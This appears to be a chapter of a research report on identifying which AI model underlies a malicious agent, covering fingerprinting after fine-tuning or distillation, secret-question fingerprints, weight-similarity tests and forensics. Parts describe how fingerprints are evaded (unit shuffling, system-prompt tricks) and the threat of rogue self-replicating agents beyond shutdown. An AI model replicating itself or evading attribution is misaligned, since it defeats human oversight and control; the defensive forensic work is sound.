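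Some services also send different requests to different models. AdaptPrint assumes that one model answers throughout a session, and it keeps the two messages for each question on the same topic partly to make it more likely that the same model answers both. Wang and colleagues tested only agents that used a single model for all six tasks. If an attacker's harness uses one model to plan and another to write messages, the replies may identify only the model that writes them.

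## Recognising a model after fine-tuning, merging or distillation

Questioning a suspect agent works best when investigators have already recorded output from the same model. But attackers can alter a model before using it, and people have published so many altered copies of popular models that investigators can't sample them all. They therefore need a way to recognise the base model from an altered copy's output.

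Current methods are poor at recognising a model after fine-tuning, merging or distillation. On the main benchmark, a leading method found about 40% of the models related to a given base while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated ones. A developer can get much more reliable results by training secret questions and answers into its model, but it must do so before anyone steals it.

### What happens to the weights

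Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial part of the other's learned weights. Four common changes affect this inheritance differently:

- Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights or, with methods like LoRA, adds a small set of new ones.
- Quantisation stores the weights with less precision, for example in 8 bits each instead of 32, so that the model needs less memory.
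- Merging combines the corresponding weights of two or more models.
- Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.4137. Fine-tuning might move it to 0.4152, and quantisation might round it to 0.41. Merging the model equally with another whose matching weight is 0.2137 would give 0.3137. In each case, the new value depends on the old one. Distillation instead trains a student model's own weights until its answers resemble the teacher's, and the student never receives the teacher's weights.

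A model can therefore descend from one developer's model and write like another's. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on answers from DeepSeek's R1, so its weights descend from Qwen but some of its habits come from R1. An investigator who traced those habits to R1 might wrongly conclude that the weights also descended from a DeepSeek model.

Descent is also a matter of degree when people merge models. *SELF* (2025) reports that its test, which compares weights directly, failed to connect the merged model dot-v2.7 with TinyLlama, one of the models in the mixture. The merge had used very little of TinyLlama, and the other methods in the comparison also missed the link. A connection that is barely detectable in the weights is unlikely to be detectable in the model's answers.

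### How LeaFBench tests for descent

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench, a benchmark for comparing methods of tracing altered models. It starts from seven open-weight base models: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, TinyLlama and two sizes of Qwen2.5. These models have between 1.1 billion and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest models available to attackers in 2026.

The benchmark contains 149 versions of these models. Sixty-five have the weights of an original model or a published variant. The other 84 use the original weights with different system prompts, token-selection settings or retrieved documents, or with simple interference such as rewritten questions.

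In each test, a method must decide whether a suspect model derives from a given source model. The 13 sources are six base models, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned form, and TinyLlama in its instruction-tuned form only. Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow requests. Pairing each source with all 149 suspects gives 1,937 tests.

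Shao and colleagues use several measures:

- AUC here compares the scores of related and unrelated pairs, and 0.5 is again chance.
- Partial AUC considers only thresholds with a false positive rate of 5% or less.
- The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of related pairs that a method finds when its threshold lets through no more than 1% of unrelated pairs.
- Mahalanobis distance measures how far apart the scores of related and unrelated pairs lie, relative to how much the scores vary.

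Accuracy alone would be misleading here because at most about one pair in seven is related, so a method that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time. LLMmap, the question-based tool, had an accuracy of 84% on LeaFBench, slightly below that.

### Results for each kind of change

Shao and colleagues tested four methods that need only a suspect's answers. LLMmap and TRAP appeared in the previous section. Model Equality Testing (MET) checks statistically whether two sets of answers could come from the same model. SEF, a simple method that the researchers built for comparison, turns each answer into a list of numbers and compares the two models' averages. The table gives the AUC for each type of suspect:

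| Suspect model | Number | LLMmap | MET | SEF | TRAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, pretrained | 6 | 0.627 | 0.770 | 0.618 | 0.586 |
| Original, instruction-tuned | 7 | 0.682 | 0.725 | 0.631 | 0.757 |
| Fine-tuned | 18 | 0.535 | 0.505 | 0.542 | 0.619 |
| Fine-tuned with few trained weights | 9 | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.532 | 0.661 |
| Quantised | 9 | 0.551 | 0.589 | 0.534 | 0.743 |
| Merged | 9 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.578 | 0.670 |
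| Distilled | 7 | 0.515 | 0.561 | 0.516 | 0.567 |

MET did barely better than chance on fine-tuned models, as did LLMmap and SEF on distilled ones. TRAP was the most robust, especially to quantisation, but distillation reduced its score to 0.567 too.

The last row measures whether a method can recognise a distilled model's base, not its teacher. LeaFBench counts DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, as a relative of Qwen. The low scores mean that a model's origin is hard to recognise after it has learned from another model's answers. This is consistent with the experiment in which two copies of one Qwen model, one trained on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, came to write very differently.

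The fine-tuned group includes copies of Qwen and Llama altered to stop them refusing requests, probably the change an attacker would want most. The results combine these copies with models for mathematics, medicine and other uses, so the figure for them alone could be higher or lower.

Alteration explains only part of these low scores, because the methods also had trouble with the originals. One reason is that about half of the tests used a pretrained model as the source, and pretrained models give more varied answers than instruction-tuned ones. LLMmap's worst case was Gemma 2, with an AUC of 0.257 for the pretrained source and 0.810 for the instruction-tuned one. An AUC of 0.257 means unrelated models usually looked more like the source than its relatives did. Most agents run instruction-tuned models, so investigators can avoid some of this problem by using those as references.

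At a 1% false positive rate, the four methods found between 23% and 36% of related pairs. TRAP was at the bottom of that range, although the TRAP paper reported recognising a suspected model more than 95% of the time at an even lower false positive rate. That figure was for recognising the model itself, while most LeaFBench suspects differ from the source model in their weights, instructions or settings. Tests that examine the weights did much better, and the best two had AUCs above 0.99.

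### SetPrint compares how answers shift

Unrelated models can give similar answers to the same question, so similar answers are weak evidence that one was derived from the other. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how two models' answers change after small changes to the question. For many of these changes, a derived model's answers should change in the same way as its source's.

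Their method, also called SetPrint, works as follows:

1. Take four short pieces of unfinished program code as the base queries.
2. Make four variants of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words.
3. Send every query to both models ten times, which takes 200 responses from each model.
4. Convert the responses into vectors with an embedding model, and average the ten for each query.
5. Subtract the average for the base query from the average for each variant. The result is a vector that describes how the answer shifted. Scale each vector to length 1, so that large shifts don't dominate.
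6. For each model, subtract the mean of its 16 shifts from every shift. This removes reactions that the model has to all the variants.
7. Compare the two models' shifts for the same variant, and average the results.

The final score is

τ = (1/K) Σ<sub>i</sub> (s<sub>i</sub> − s̄) · (t<sub>i</sub> − t̄)

Here K is the number of variants, s<sub>i</sub> and t<sub>i</sub> are the source's and the suspect's shifts for variant i, and s̄ and t̄ are their means. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products. If τ exceeds a threshold, the method classifies the suspect as derived from the source.

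Suppose there are only two variants and each shift has two numbers. The source's shifts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a derived model's are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An unrelated model reacts to every misspelling the same way, perhaps by asking what the user meant, so both of its shifts are (0.6, 0.8). Without step 6, the derived model would score 0.9 and the unrelated one 0.7, which are fairly close. With the means removed, the derived model scores 0.3 and the unrelated one 0.

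Han and colleagues confirmed that the method depends on matching the variants. When they shuffled the suspect model's shifts, so that the method compared reactions to different misspellings, the AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.494, which is no better than chance.

### Estimating a model's sensitivity

ZeroPrint, an earlier method from *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also changes the questions, but tries to estimate a general rule for how a model's answers change in response. The paper notes that weights identify a model almost perfectly, so it looks for a feature of the answers that preserves as much information about the weights as possible.

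A simple unit of a neural network computes y = f(wx + k), where x is the input, w is a weight, k is a constant and f is a curved function. Because f compresses its input, the output y loses some of the information about w. The gradient, or the rate at which y changes with x, is w f′(wx + k), which has w as a factor. Under certain approximations, the gradient provably carries at least four times as much information about w as the output does. The proof covers only a single unit with random inputs, so it gives a reason to try the approach on a language model but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

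Investigators can't calculate gradients without the weights, but they can estimate them by changing the input slightly and measuring the effect on the output. Mathematicians call this zeroth-order estimation. ZeroPrint applies it to text:

1. Take two unfinished pieces of code, and make four variants of each by replacing three words with words of similar meaning.
2. Send all ten queries to the model 20 times each, and average the embeddings of the answers to each query.
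3. For every variant, calculate how far the question moved from the original, Δx, and how far the answer moved, Δy.
4. Find the matrix J that best predicts the answer's movement from the question's.
5. Average the two matrices, one for each piece of code. The result is the model's fingerprint.
6. Calculate the correlation between the fingerprints of the source and the suspect, and report a match if it exceeds a threshold.

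Step 4 chooses the J that minimises

Σ<sub>j</sub> ‖Δy<sub>j</sub> − JΔx<sub>j</sub>‖² + α‖J‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second discourages large entries in J, and α sets its strength. If each question and answer were a single number, and changing the question by 0.2 changed the answer by 0.1 while changing it by 0.4 changed the answer by 0.2, J would be about 0.5. With the researchers' settings, J is a 768-by-768 matrix, and the method estimates its almost 590,000 entries from four variants. Many different matrices would fit so few variants, so the method needs the second term.

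Using 14 variants of each piece of code instead of four improved the estimate and raised ZeroPrint's AUC from 0.720 to 0.778, but required 600 responses instead of 200. SetPrint reached almost the same AUC with 200 responses. ZeroPrint's AUC was only 0.622 with questions from a general question-and-answer test instead of code, so it would probably work worse on a scam chatbot that discusses only investments.

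Shao and colleagues also tried ZeroPrint on closed models. Two fingerprints of GPT-4o mini had a similarity of 0.943, while its similarity to models from three other developers was between 0.53 and 0.58. This confirms that the fingerprint is repeatable, but matching an unaltered model with itself is much easier than recognising a fine-tuned copy.

### How many relatives the newer methods find

| Method | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
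|---|---:|---:|
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 25% |
| TRAP | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | 0.661 | 33% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.720 | 37% |
| SetPrint | 0.776 | 40% |

These are overall results on LeaFBench. The published results for the two newer methods aren't broken down by kind of change, so they don't show how well either method recognises fine-tuned or merged models. More than half of the suspect models had unaltered weights and differed only in their instructions, settings or surroundings, so the detection rate for models with altered weights could be well below 40%.

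When Han and colleagues ran ZeroPrint themselves, it found 32% of related pairs instead of 37%. They also tested a method that learns from labelled pairs of models. Its AUC was 0.806, higher than SetPrint's, but it found only 29% of related pairs at the strict threshold, so an investigator who wants to avoid false accusations would do better with SetPrint.

A 1% false positive rate can produce more false matches than correct ones when there are many possible base models. Suppose investigators compare one agent with 100 base models, including the right one. At SetPrint's rates, they would identify the right one 40% of the time, and the other 99 would produce about one false match on average. Over many such cases, only about 29% of matches would be correct. If other evidence had already narrowed the list to five base models, about 91% of matches would be correct.

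### Models that give another developer's name

Some models introduce themselves as a different company's model, and people often take this as proof of distillation. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that trains its model on Claude's answers may include some in which Claude gives its name, and the model can learn to repeat them.

But a model can pick up such a name in other ways. Public web pages contain many conversations with well-known chatbots, so a developer may train on them without querying the other company's service. The operator's system prompt may also supply the name. If a reseller has secretly substituted one model for another, the name may be correct and the service mislabelled.

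A false name is weak evidence of distillation if undistilled models often give the same name. On one of the decoy services described earlier, 13 of 15 models identified themselves at least once as the same older version of Claude. Suppose 90% of models distilled from Claude would do this, and so would 80% of other models. An investigator who had put the probability of distillation at 50% should then raise it only to about 53%. A false name would be much better evidence if the model gave it consistently, without a system prompt, and few other models gave it.

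A model giving its correct name is not evidence against distillation, since developers can remove the teacher model's name from the training answers. Even if an agent that calls itself Claude was distilled from Claude, it may be running on weights that Anthropic never had.

### Secret questions and answers

A developer that worries about theft doesn't have to rely on habits its model acquired by accident. It can add an embedded fingerprint, like the French watermark described earlier, but made of secret questions to which only its model gives the expected answers. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a method for doing this:

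1. The owner chooses ten secret questions. They can be strings of random tokens, or meaningful questions that hardly anybody would ask.
2. The owner draws up a list of 256 ordinary replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, a hash function turns the question, the full set of questions and the list of replies into a number that looks random. The last part of that number, between 0 and 255, selects the reply.
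4. The owner fine-tunes the model until it gives each selected reply with a probability of at least 90%. The training also includes random text around the questions, many different system prompts, and ordinary questions with the model's usual answers.

To test a suspect model, the owner asks it the ten questions and counts the replies that begin with the expected words. Two or more count as a match.

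The hash stops people from making up a fingerprint afterwards. Without it, somebody could ask another company's model ten questions, write down the answers and claim to have planted them. The hash determines each reply from the full set of questions, so changing any question changes every reply.

Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives any one expected reply by chance 0.1% of the time. The probability of at least two matches in ten is then

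1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. If each question works 90% of the time on the owner's model, the test almost never misses it.

One in 22,000 is low for a single honest test, but a dishonest claimant could privately try thousands of question sets and present the one that happened to match. Owners can answer this objection by requiring more than two matches, or by depositing the questions with a third party before any dispute.

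### What survives further training

Quantising the models to 8 bits barely changed the fingerprint. In most of the models Russinovich and colleagues tested, the probability of the secret replies fell by less than 0.5%, and the largest fall was under 2.5%.

Fine-tuning did more damage. The researchers trained two fingerprinted Llama 3 models further on general instructions, medical conversations or both. They then calculated how many times an owner would have to run the test to have a 99% chance of getting two different correct replies. The ranges cover eight set-ups, from no system prompt to instructions such as answering like a pirate:

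| Model and further training | Random questions | Meaningful questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pretrained, general instructions | 1–2 | 1–270 |
| Pretrained, general instructions then medical | 2–6 | 3–35 |
| Instruction-tuned, medical | 1–25 | 1–2 |

Most results were near the low end, so the fingerprint usually remained. But repeated tests give an unrelated model more chances to match. If each answer is an independent draw with the assumed 0.1% chance, the false positive rate rises to about 2.4% after 25 rounds and about 72% after 270. A match is therefore strong evidence after one or two rounds but almost no evidence after 270.

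Paraphrasing every answer with GPT-4o left two of the ten fingerprints detectable, the minimum for a match. The robustness tests covered neither merging nor distillation. Merging would probably weaken the secret replies, and more so when the fingerprinted model makes up less of the mixture. A student model trained on the fingerprinted model's everyday answers would probably not learn the secret replies at all, because the questions behind those answers would rarely include the secret ones.

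*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports a partial check of Chain & Hash by other researchers. They rebuilt the method, including the replies and system prompts missing from the official release, and tested it on three models with three to seven billion weights each. Between 70% and 90% of the fingerprints worked, compared with 94% to 100% in the original study. This is still far more than two in ten, and the same models without fingerprints produced no matches.

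According to Gloaguen and colleagues, Instructional Fingerprinting trains a model to give one secret reply to eight random queries, and a single correct reply counts as a match. Scalable Fingerprinting uses 1,024 pairs, such as answering "Deutsch" when asked for Germany's official language. Having many pairs helps because each ownership test reveals the questions it uses, and a thief can then block them. Russinovich and colleagues, who developed a competing method, found that an instruction to be courteous almost eliminated Instructional Fingerprinting's secret reply, and that telling the model to talk like a pirate reduced Scalable Fingerprinting's success rate to below 10%. An optional setting restored that rate to about 90%, but the model then followed its ordinary instructions less reliably.

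### Why the fingerprint has to come before the theft

Embedded fingerprints suit closed models because only the owner has an authorised copy of the weights. If someone else's service gives the secret replies without passing requests to the owner's service, somebody has probably copied the weights. The owner can test for this without seeing the suspect's weights or knowing what instructions the suspect has given the model. With an open-weight model, the same replies would show only that the suspect used weights anyone could download.

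Like other tests that question the model, this one can't help investigators who have only the logs of a break-in. They would also need the model owner's help, because the questions have to stay secret.

As with watermarks trained into the weights, a developer can't add a fingerprint to a copy it no longer controls. If a thief takes the weights in March and the developer adds a fingerprint in April, the fingerprint questions will work only on the developer's copy. Developers therefore have to fingerprint each model as soon as its weights exist, including research prototypes they never intend to release, like the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

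## Comparing recovered weights with known models

Investigators who obtain a model's weights, for example by seizing or copying the machine that ran an attacker's agent, can compare them directly with known models, even if the model has no embedded fingerprint. A single calculation identifies an exact copy of a published file. Tests that tolerate changes identified even heavily altered copies in nearly all published trials, but they can't always distinguish a model's parent from its sibling. If the weights came from a closed model, only its developer has a copy to compare them with.

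### Exact copies

Investigators calculate the hash of each recovered file and look for it among the hashes of published models. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, two different files have practically no chance of having the same hash.

A matching hash identifies the exact file, but any change to the file breaks the match. Changing one weight out of billions from 0.4137 to 0.4138 produces a completely different hash, and investigators can't tell from the two hashes how small the change was. Quantising the model also breaks the match, as does converting the file to another format, even if every weight keeps its value. Investigators can sometimes get around this by hashing each weight matrix separately. If the attacker fine-tuned only a few layers, the matrices in the other layers will still match.

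The base model's hash can also match the published one even though the agent ran on a modified model. Methods such as LoRA can store the added weights in a separate file, called an adapter, and leave the original file unchanged. Staeves and colleagues therefore recommend looking for adaptations and saved training checkpoints as well as the base model.

### Similarity of the weights

If no hash matches, investigators can treat the recovered weights and a known model's weights as two long vectors and calculate their cosine similarity. Light fine-tuning changes the weights very little, so a fine-tuned copy usually scores close to 1, while unrelated models score close to 0.

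An attacker can defeat this comparison by shuffling the model's units, without affecting how the model works. Each layer of a neural network contains many units, and their order doesn't matter as long as their connections move with them. Suppose a layer has two units and two inputs. The first unit multiplies the inputs by 2 and 1, and the second multiplies them by 0 and 3. The layer's output is the first unit's result plus twice the second's. Written in order, the weights are (2, 1, 0, 3, 1, 2). Swapping the units gives (0, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1). The output stays the same, but the cosine similarity of the two lists is only 10/19, or about 0.53. With thousands of units, shuffling would bring the similarity close to 0.

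*HuRef* (2023) compares quantities that reordering can't change. In the example, one such quantity is the result of multiplying each unit's input weights by its output weight and adding up the products. Before the swap it is 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (2, 7), and afterwards it is 2 × (0, 3) + 1 × (2, 1), which is also (2, 7). HuRef calculates three such quantities, called invariant terms. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), they come from the model's attention and feed-forward layers, the two main parts of each block in a modern language model.

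### Similarity of the activations

Investigators with the weights can also run the model and record its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare two models' activations on the same 200 texts. For every pair of texts i and j, they calculate how similar the activations are within the first model, a<sub>ij</sub>, and within the second, b<sub>ij</sub>. They then compare the two tables of similarities:

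CKA = Σ a<sub>ij</sub>b<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ a<sub>ij</sub>² × Σ b<sub>ij</sub>²)

CKA stands for centred kernel alignment. "Centred" means that the method first subtracts each unit's average activation. In the simplest version, a<sub>ij</sub> is the sum of the products of matching activations for texts i and j.

Suppose the source model has two units, and its centred activations for three texts are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Swapping the units changes them to (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), but every a<sub>ij</sub> stays the same, so the shuffled copy scores 1. An unrelated model with a single unit and activations of 0, 1 and −1 scores 4/√(40 × 4), or about 0.32. The two models can have different numbers of units, so the method also works on models that have been pruned by removing units or layers.

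Zhang and colleagues tested REEF alongside plain cosine similarity and a measure based on HuRef's invariant terms:

| Altered model | Plain cosine | HuRef's terms | REEF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna, fine-tuned on 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath, fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Llemma, fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |
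| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, pruned and retrained | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.968 |
| EvoLLM-JP, merged from three models | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.937–0.964 |
| Llama 2 with its units reordered | 0.000 | 0.192 | 1.000 |

REEF's average similarity score was 0.96 for models derived from Llama 2 and 0.24 for unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report error rates, so an investigator would have to choose a threshold. They also tried to evade REEF by fine-tuning a model to change its activations, but this ruined the model.

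The other two methods may be better than the table suggests. WizardMath's score of 0.025 for plain cosine similarity is suspicious, because WizardMath had far less extra training than Llemma and HuRef's terms still matched almost perfectly. Adding even one entry to the model's vocabulary could explain the low score, since it would shift every later number in the long list and spoil a comparison made position by position. HuRef's terms should also survive reordering, and they did for a Mistral and a Qwen model, with scores of 0.98 and 0.99, so the 0.192 for Llama 2 is hard to explain.

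The result for the merged model is also less informative than it looks. The three source models all descend from Mistral 7B, so each would resemble the merged model even if it had contributed very little to it.

A moderate REEF score may reflect imitation instead of inherited weights. FuseLLM started from Llama 2 and was trained to reproduce the outputs of OpenLLaMA and MPT. It scored 0.9996 with Llama 2. Its scores with the two models it imitated were 0.67 and 0.62, far above the average for unrelated models.

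### Testing whether two models share a starting point

Developers normally begin training by filling a new model with random numbers. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models began from separate sets. They calculate a p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would look at least this similar by chance. One version works as follows:

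1. Take the same layer from both models, and treat the incoming weights of each unit as a vector.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every unit in one model and every unit in the other. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairs follow the units' original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units.
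4. Convert r into a p-value, then combine the p-values from all the layers.

Suppose the source's four units are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A fine-tuned copy might have (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8), (−1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.9). Each unit pairs with the one in the same position, so every d is 0 and r is 1. If the suspect's units were instead (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), the source's units would pair with positions 2, 4, 1 and 3. The squared values of d would sum to 10, and r would be 0.

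In independently trained models, every order of units is equally likely because the random start gives no position a special role. Four units would line up perfectly by chance once in 24 cases, and ten units once in about 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units. These odds don't depend on the training data, so two models trained on the same text should not produce extra false matches.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture, which made 69 related pairs and 141 unrelated ones. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values, including Llama 2 and Llemma, even though Llemma's extra training was more than a third as long as Llama 2's original training. They also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, and confirmed that it was related to Llama 2-70B. The p-value was below 10<sup>−307</sup>, compared with 0.57 for Llama 3.1-70B, an unrelated model of the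 same size.

#### Shuffled and pruned copies

Reordering defeats this version of the test. In the toy example, the suspect with an r of 0 could be an exact copy of the source with its units shuffled. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version for the many current models in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. An attacker who moves a unit has to move both sets together, or the model's output will change. The test pairs the source's units with the suspect's twice, once using the activations from each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Both pairings would give positions 2, 4, 1 and 3 for the shuffled copy, but they should agree only by chance for unrelated models.

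This version also separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It still found the connection after the researchers replaced and retrained any one of a model's 32 feed-forward layers. They did not retrain all 32 at once, which would be much more work for an attacker. The test could show which layers Meta had kept when it pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B.

These p-values could largely prevent the false matches that methods like SetPrint produce when investigators search a long list of models. With a p-value threshold of one in a billion, comparing a suspect's weights with 1,000 wrong models would produce a false match about once in a million searches. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the first version of the test. The second version produced the expected spread of p-values on 141 unrelated pairs, which is too few to confirm a one-in-a-billion error rate.

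Neither version of the test shows whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. Both versions also treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher. If investigators recovered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the test should connect it with Qwen2.5-14B but not with DeepSeek's R1.

### Lineage tools and mixed ancestry

Investigators can also use Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit. Released in April 2026, it compares two models' architecture, tokenizers and weights, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco tested it on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. ClawdBytes' *The Problem Nobody Wants to Talk About* (2026) reports that it misclassified four pairs, all involving extreme changes such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four narrower layers. That implies no false matches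 among the 56 unrelated pairs, but the sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 5%.

In Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Models don't have passports*, researchers from Cisco and the company VAIL examined whether a model's ancestry stays visible after another company releases it under a new name. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own weights. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco's method compared weights, while VAIL's compared the scores that models gave to possible next tokens:

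| Origin of the Nemotron weights | Qwen share of closest models, Cisco | Qwen share of closest models, VAIL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen share of whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods recovered the documented order, so an American company's name on a model doesn't show that its weights originated with that company. But the effect is modest: of the 15 models Cisco found closest to a Qwen-based Nemotron, about three were Qwen models, compared with about two expected from the catalogue. An investigator could use such a list to choose candidates for a direct comparison, but not to identify the base model.

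Chang and colleagues require documentation, verified checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis as proof of descent, and don't accept statistical similarity alone, even between weights. That is sensible for similarity scores, which can have several causes. A p-value as small as Miqu's makes coincidence unlikely, but investigators would still need other evidence to establish how one model came from another. They should also define descent, because Cisco's definition includes formal distillation and Zhu and colleagues' test does not.

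### Who holds the reference copy

Anyone, including a defendant's expert, can download an open-weight model and repeat the comparison. With a closed model, investigators need the developer's cooperation. For an exact copy, the developer only has to compare hashes, which reveal nothing useful about the weights. If the attacker has altered the model, investigators could give the recovered file to the developer, or both sides could give their files to a neutral examiner.

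A developer that makes the comparison alone could report a false result. It could also fine-tune the recovered model and present the modified version as its original. Depositing a time-stamped hash of every model before any theft would prevent the second deception, because the developer would have to produce a file that matches the earlier hash.

HuRef lets a developer publish a model's fingerprint without publishing its weights. The developer turns the invariant terms into an image and publishes it with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the image was calculated correctly from weights the developer has committed to, without revealing them. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a simpler fingerprint, which should be easier to prove correct. This fingerprint records how a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, in as few as 512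 bits. It also changes when somebody tampers with the model's safety training. That could reveal that an attacker had removed the model's refusals, but it might also weaken the match with the original.

### Preserving the evidence

Investigators can lose evidence by switching the machine off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend collecting the most short-lived evidence first, including the contents of the accelerator chips' memory and the text the model was processing. If the attacker encrypted the disk, memory may hold the only readable copy of the weights. The software that loaded the model may have rearranged or quantised the weights, so a copy from memory may not match a published hash. Investigators can still compare the weights themselves with those of known models.

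Investigators should hash and sign every file as soon as they copy it, work only on duplicates, and record everyone who handles the evidence. Repeating the hash later shows whether a file has changed since the seizure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that existing forensic standards from NIST and ISO cover these principles but don't describe model weights in detail. For tests like REEF, investigators also need to save the input texts and software versions so another expert can repeat the result. If the weights belong to a closed model, the evidence is a working copy of that model, so investigators have to protect it from a second theft.

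Training records can provide information missing from the weights. A series of checkpoints may reveal which model the attacker started from and the order in which they made changes. Staeves and colleagues point out that renting training hardware can leave a record of contracts, payments and usage, which may lead investigators to a person.

Finding a model on a machine doesn't prove that the model carried out the attack, since the disk may hold several. Session logs can link one of them to the victim's records. A memory capture shows which model was loaded when investigators arrived, but a different one may have been running during the attack.

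## Tracing a population of rogue agents to one model

A seized machine holds one copy of an agent, but an agent that copies itself could run on thousands of machines with nobody in control of it. METR calls this scenario rogue replication in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), it could begin if a person deliberately released such an agent or if an agent started copying itself on its own initiative. Once the copies had spread, there would be no one place from which to shut them all down.

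A large population gives investigators more evidence because they can combine what many copies wrote. This combined evidence can look overwhelming and still point to the wrong model. If the agents run an open-weight model, capturing one copy may be enough to identify the exact weights, but if they run a stolen closed model, investigators need the developer's help.

### What responders want to know

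The research institute RAND ran four exercises in 2025 on how the US government might respond to such a population (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants, many of them current or former officials, played the president's senior security advisers in a scenario where a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who was responsible until a week later in the game, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

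The participants wanted conflicting responses depending on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare to deter further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They therefore asked for a faster way to attribute AI-enabled attacks and for the ability to capture and study the models involved.

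Identifying the model would not by itself show who was running the agents. If they ran on a Chinese open-weight model, anyone could have downloaded it, and the agents might have had no operator at all.

### Four possible origins

The model's origin largely determines which evidence exists and who can check it:

| Origin of the model | Best evidence | Who can check it | Most precise answer |
|---|---|---|---|
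| Unmodified open-weight model | Weights from a captured machine | Anyone | Exact weights |
| Fine-tuned descendant | Weights from a captured machine | Anyone | Exact weights if the altered copy is public, otherwise the base model |
| Stolen closed model | Weights from a captured machine | The developer | Exact weights |
| Provider's service or developer's own machines | Request logs | The provider or developer | Deployment |

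#### An unmodified open-weight model

An agent that depends on a provider's service stops working if the provider cuts off its access. For this reason, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses smaller open-weight models in its experimental worm, a program that breaks into one machine after another and copies itself to each.

If the copies carry their weights with them, investigators can hash the weight file on a captured machine and compare the hash with those of published models. Suppose investigators have a 2% chance of recovering readable weights from any one machine, because most copies encrypt or delete them. If the chances are independent, investigators who capture 100 machines have an 87% chance of recovering readable weights from at least one (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>).

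Some copies may hold no weights and send requests to a few powerful machines that run the model. A captured copy would then reveal the address of one of these machines, and investigators could try to seize the machine at that address. Until they recover some weights, they have only the agents' behaviour, writing and declared names, which can suggest a model family or version.

#### A fine-tuned descendant

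*Stinging the Swarm* (2026) gives an idea of what such a population might look like. The researchers sent 2,400 agents, all running one published variant of Llama-3.3-70B, against a simulated controller for water pumps. Somebody had removed the variant's tendency to refuse requests, and the researchers chose it because they couldn't study attacks with a model that refused to carry them out.

If real agents ran that variant, its hash would match that of the published file. A private variant's hash would match no published file, so investigators would have to compare weights to find its base model.

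Even the hash of an unknown variant is useful, because responders can share it, and anyone who finds a file with the same hash on another machine will know that both copies run the same weights.

Without the weights, investigators might get no further than the family, since methods that use only a model's answers miss most such relationships.

#### Stolen closed weights

Only the developer can compare recovered weights with the original or, if the agents accept messages, ask them its secret fingerprint questions. The agents' writing and declared names can suggest a developer or version to outsiders, but don't show whether anyone stole the weights.

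A model's answers depend on its weights, instructions, context and token-selection settings. If all of these are the same, a stolen copy and the developer's own service produce the same answers with the same probabilities, so even a perfect classifier could not tell which one produced a writing sample.

Any differences must come from outside the weights. The developer's service may add a watermark that the thief's software doesn't. Finding the watermark would therefore point towards the service, but its absence would prove little.

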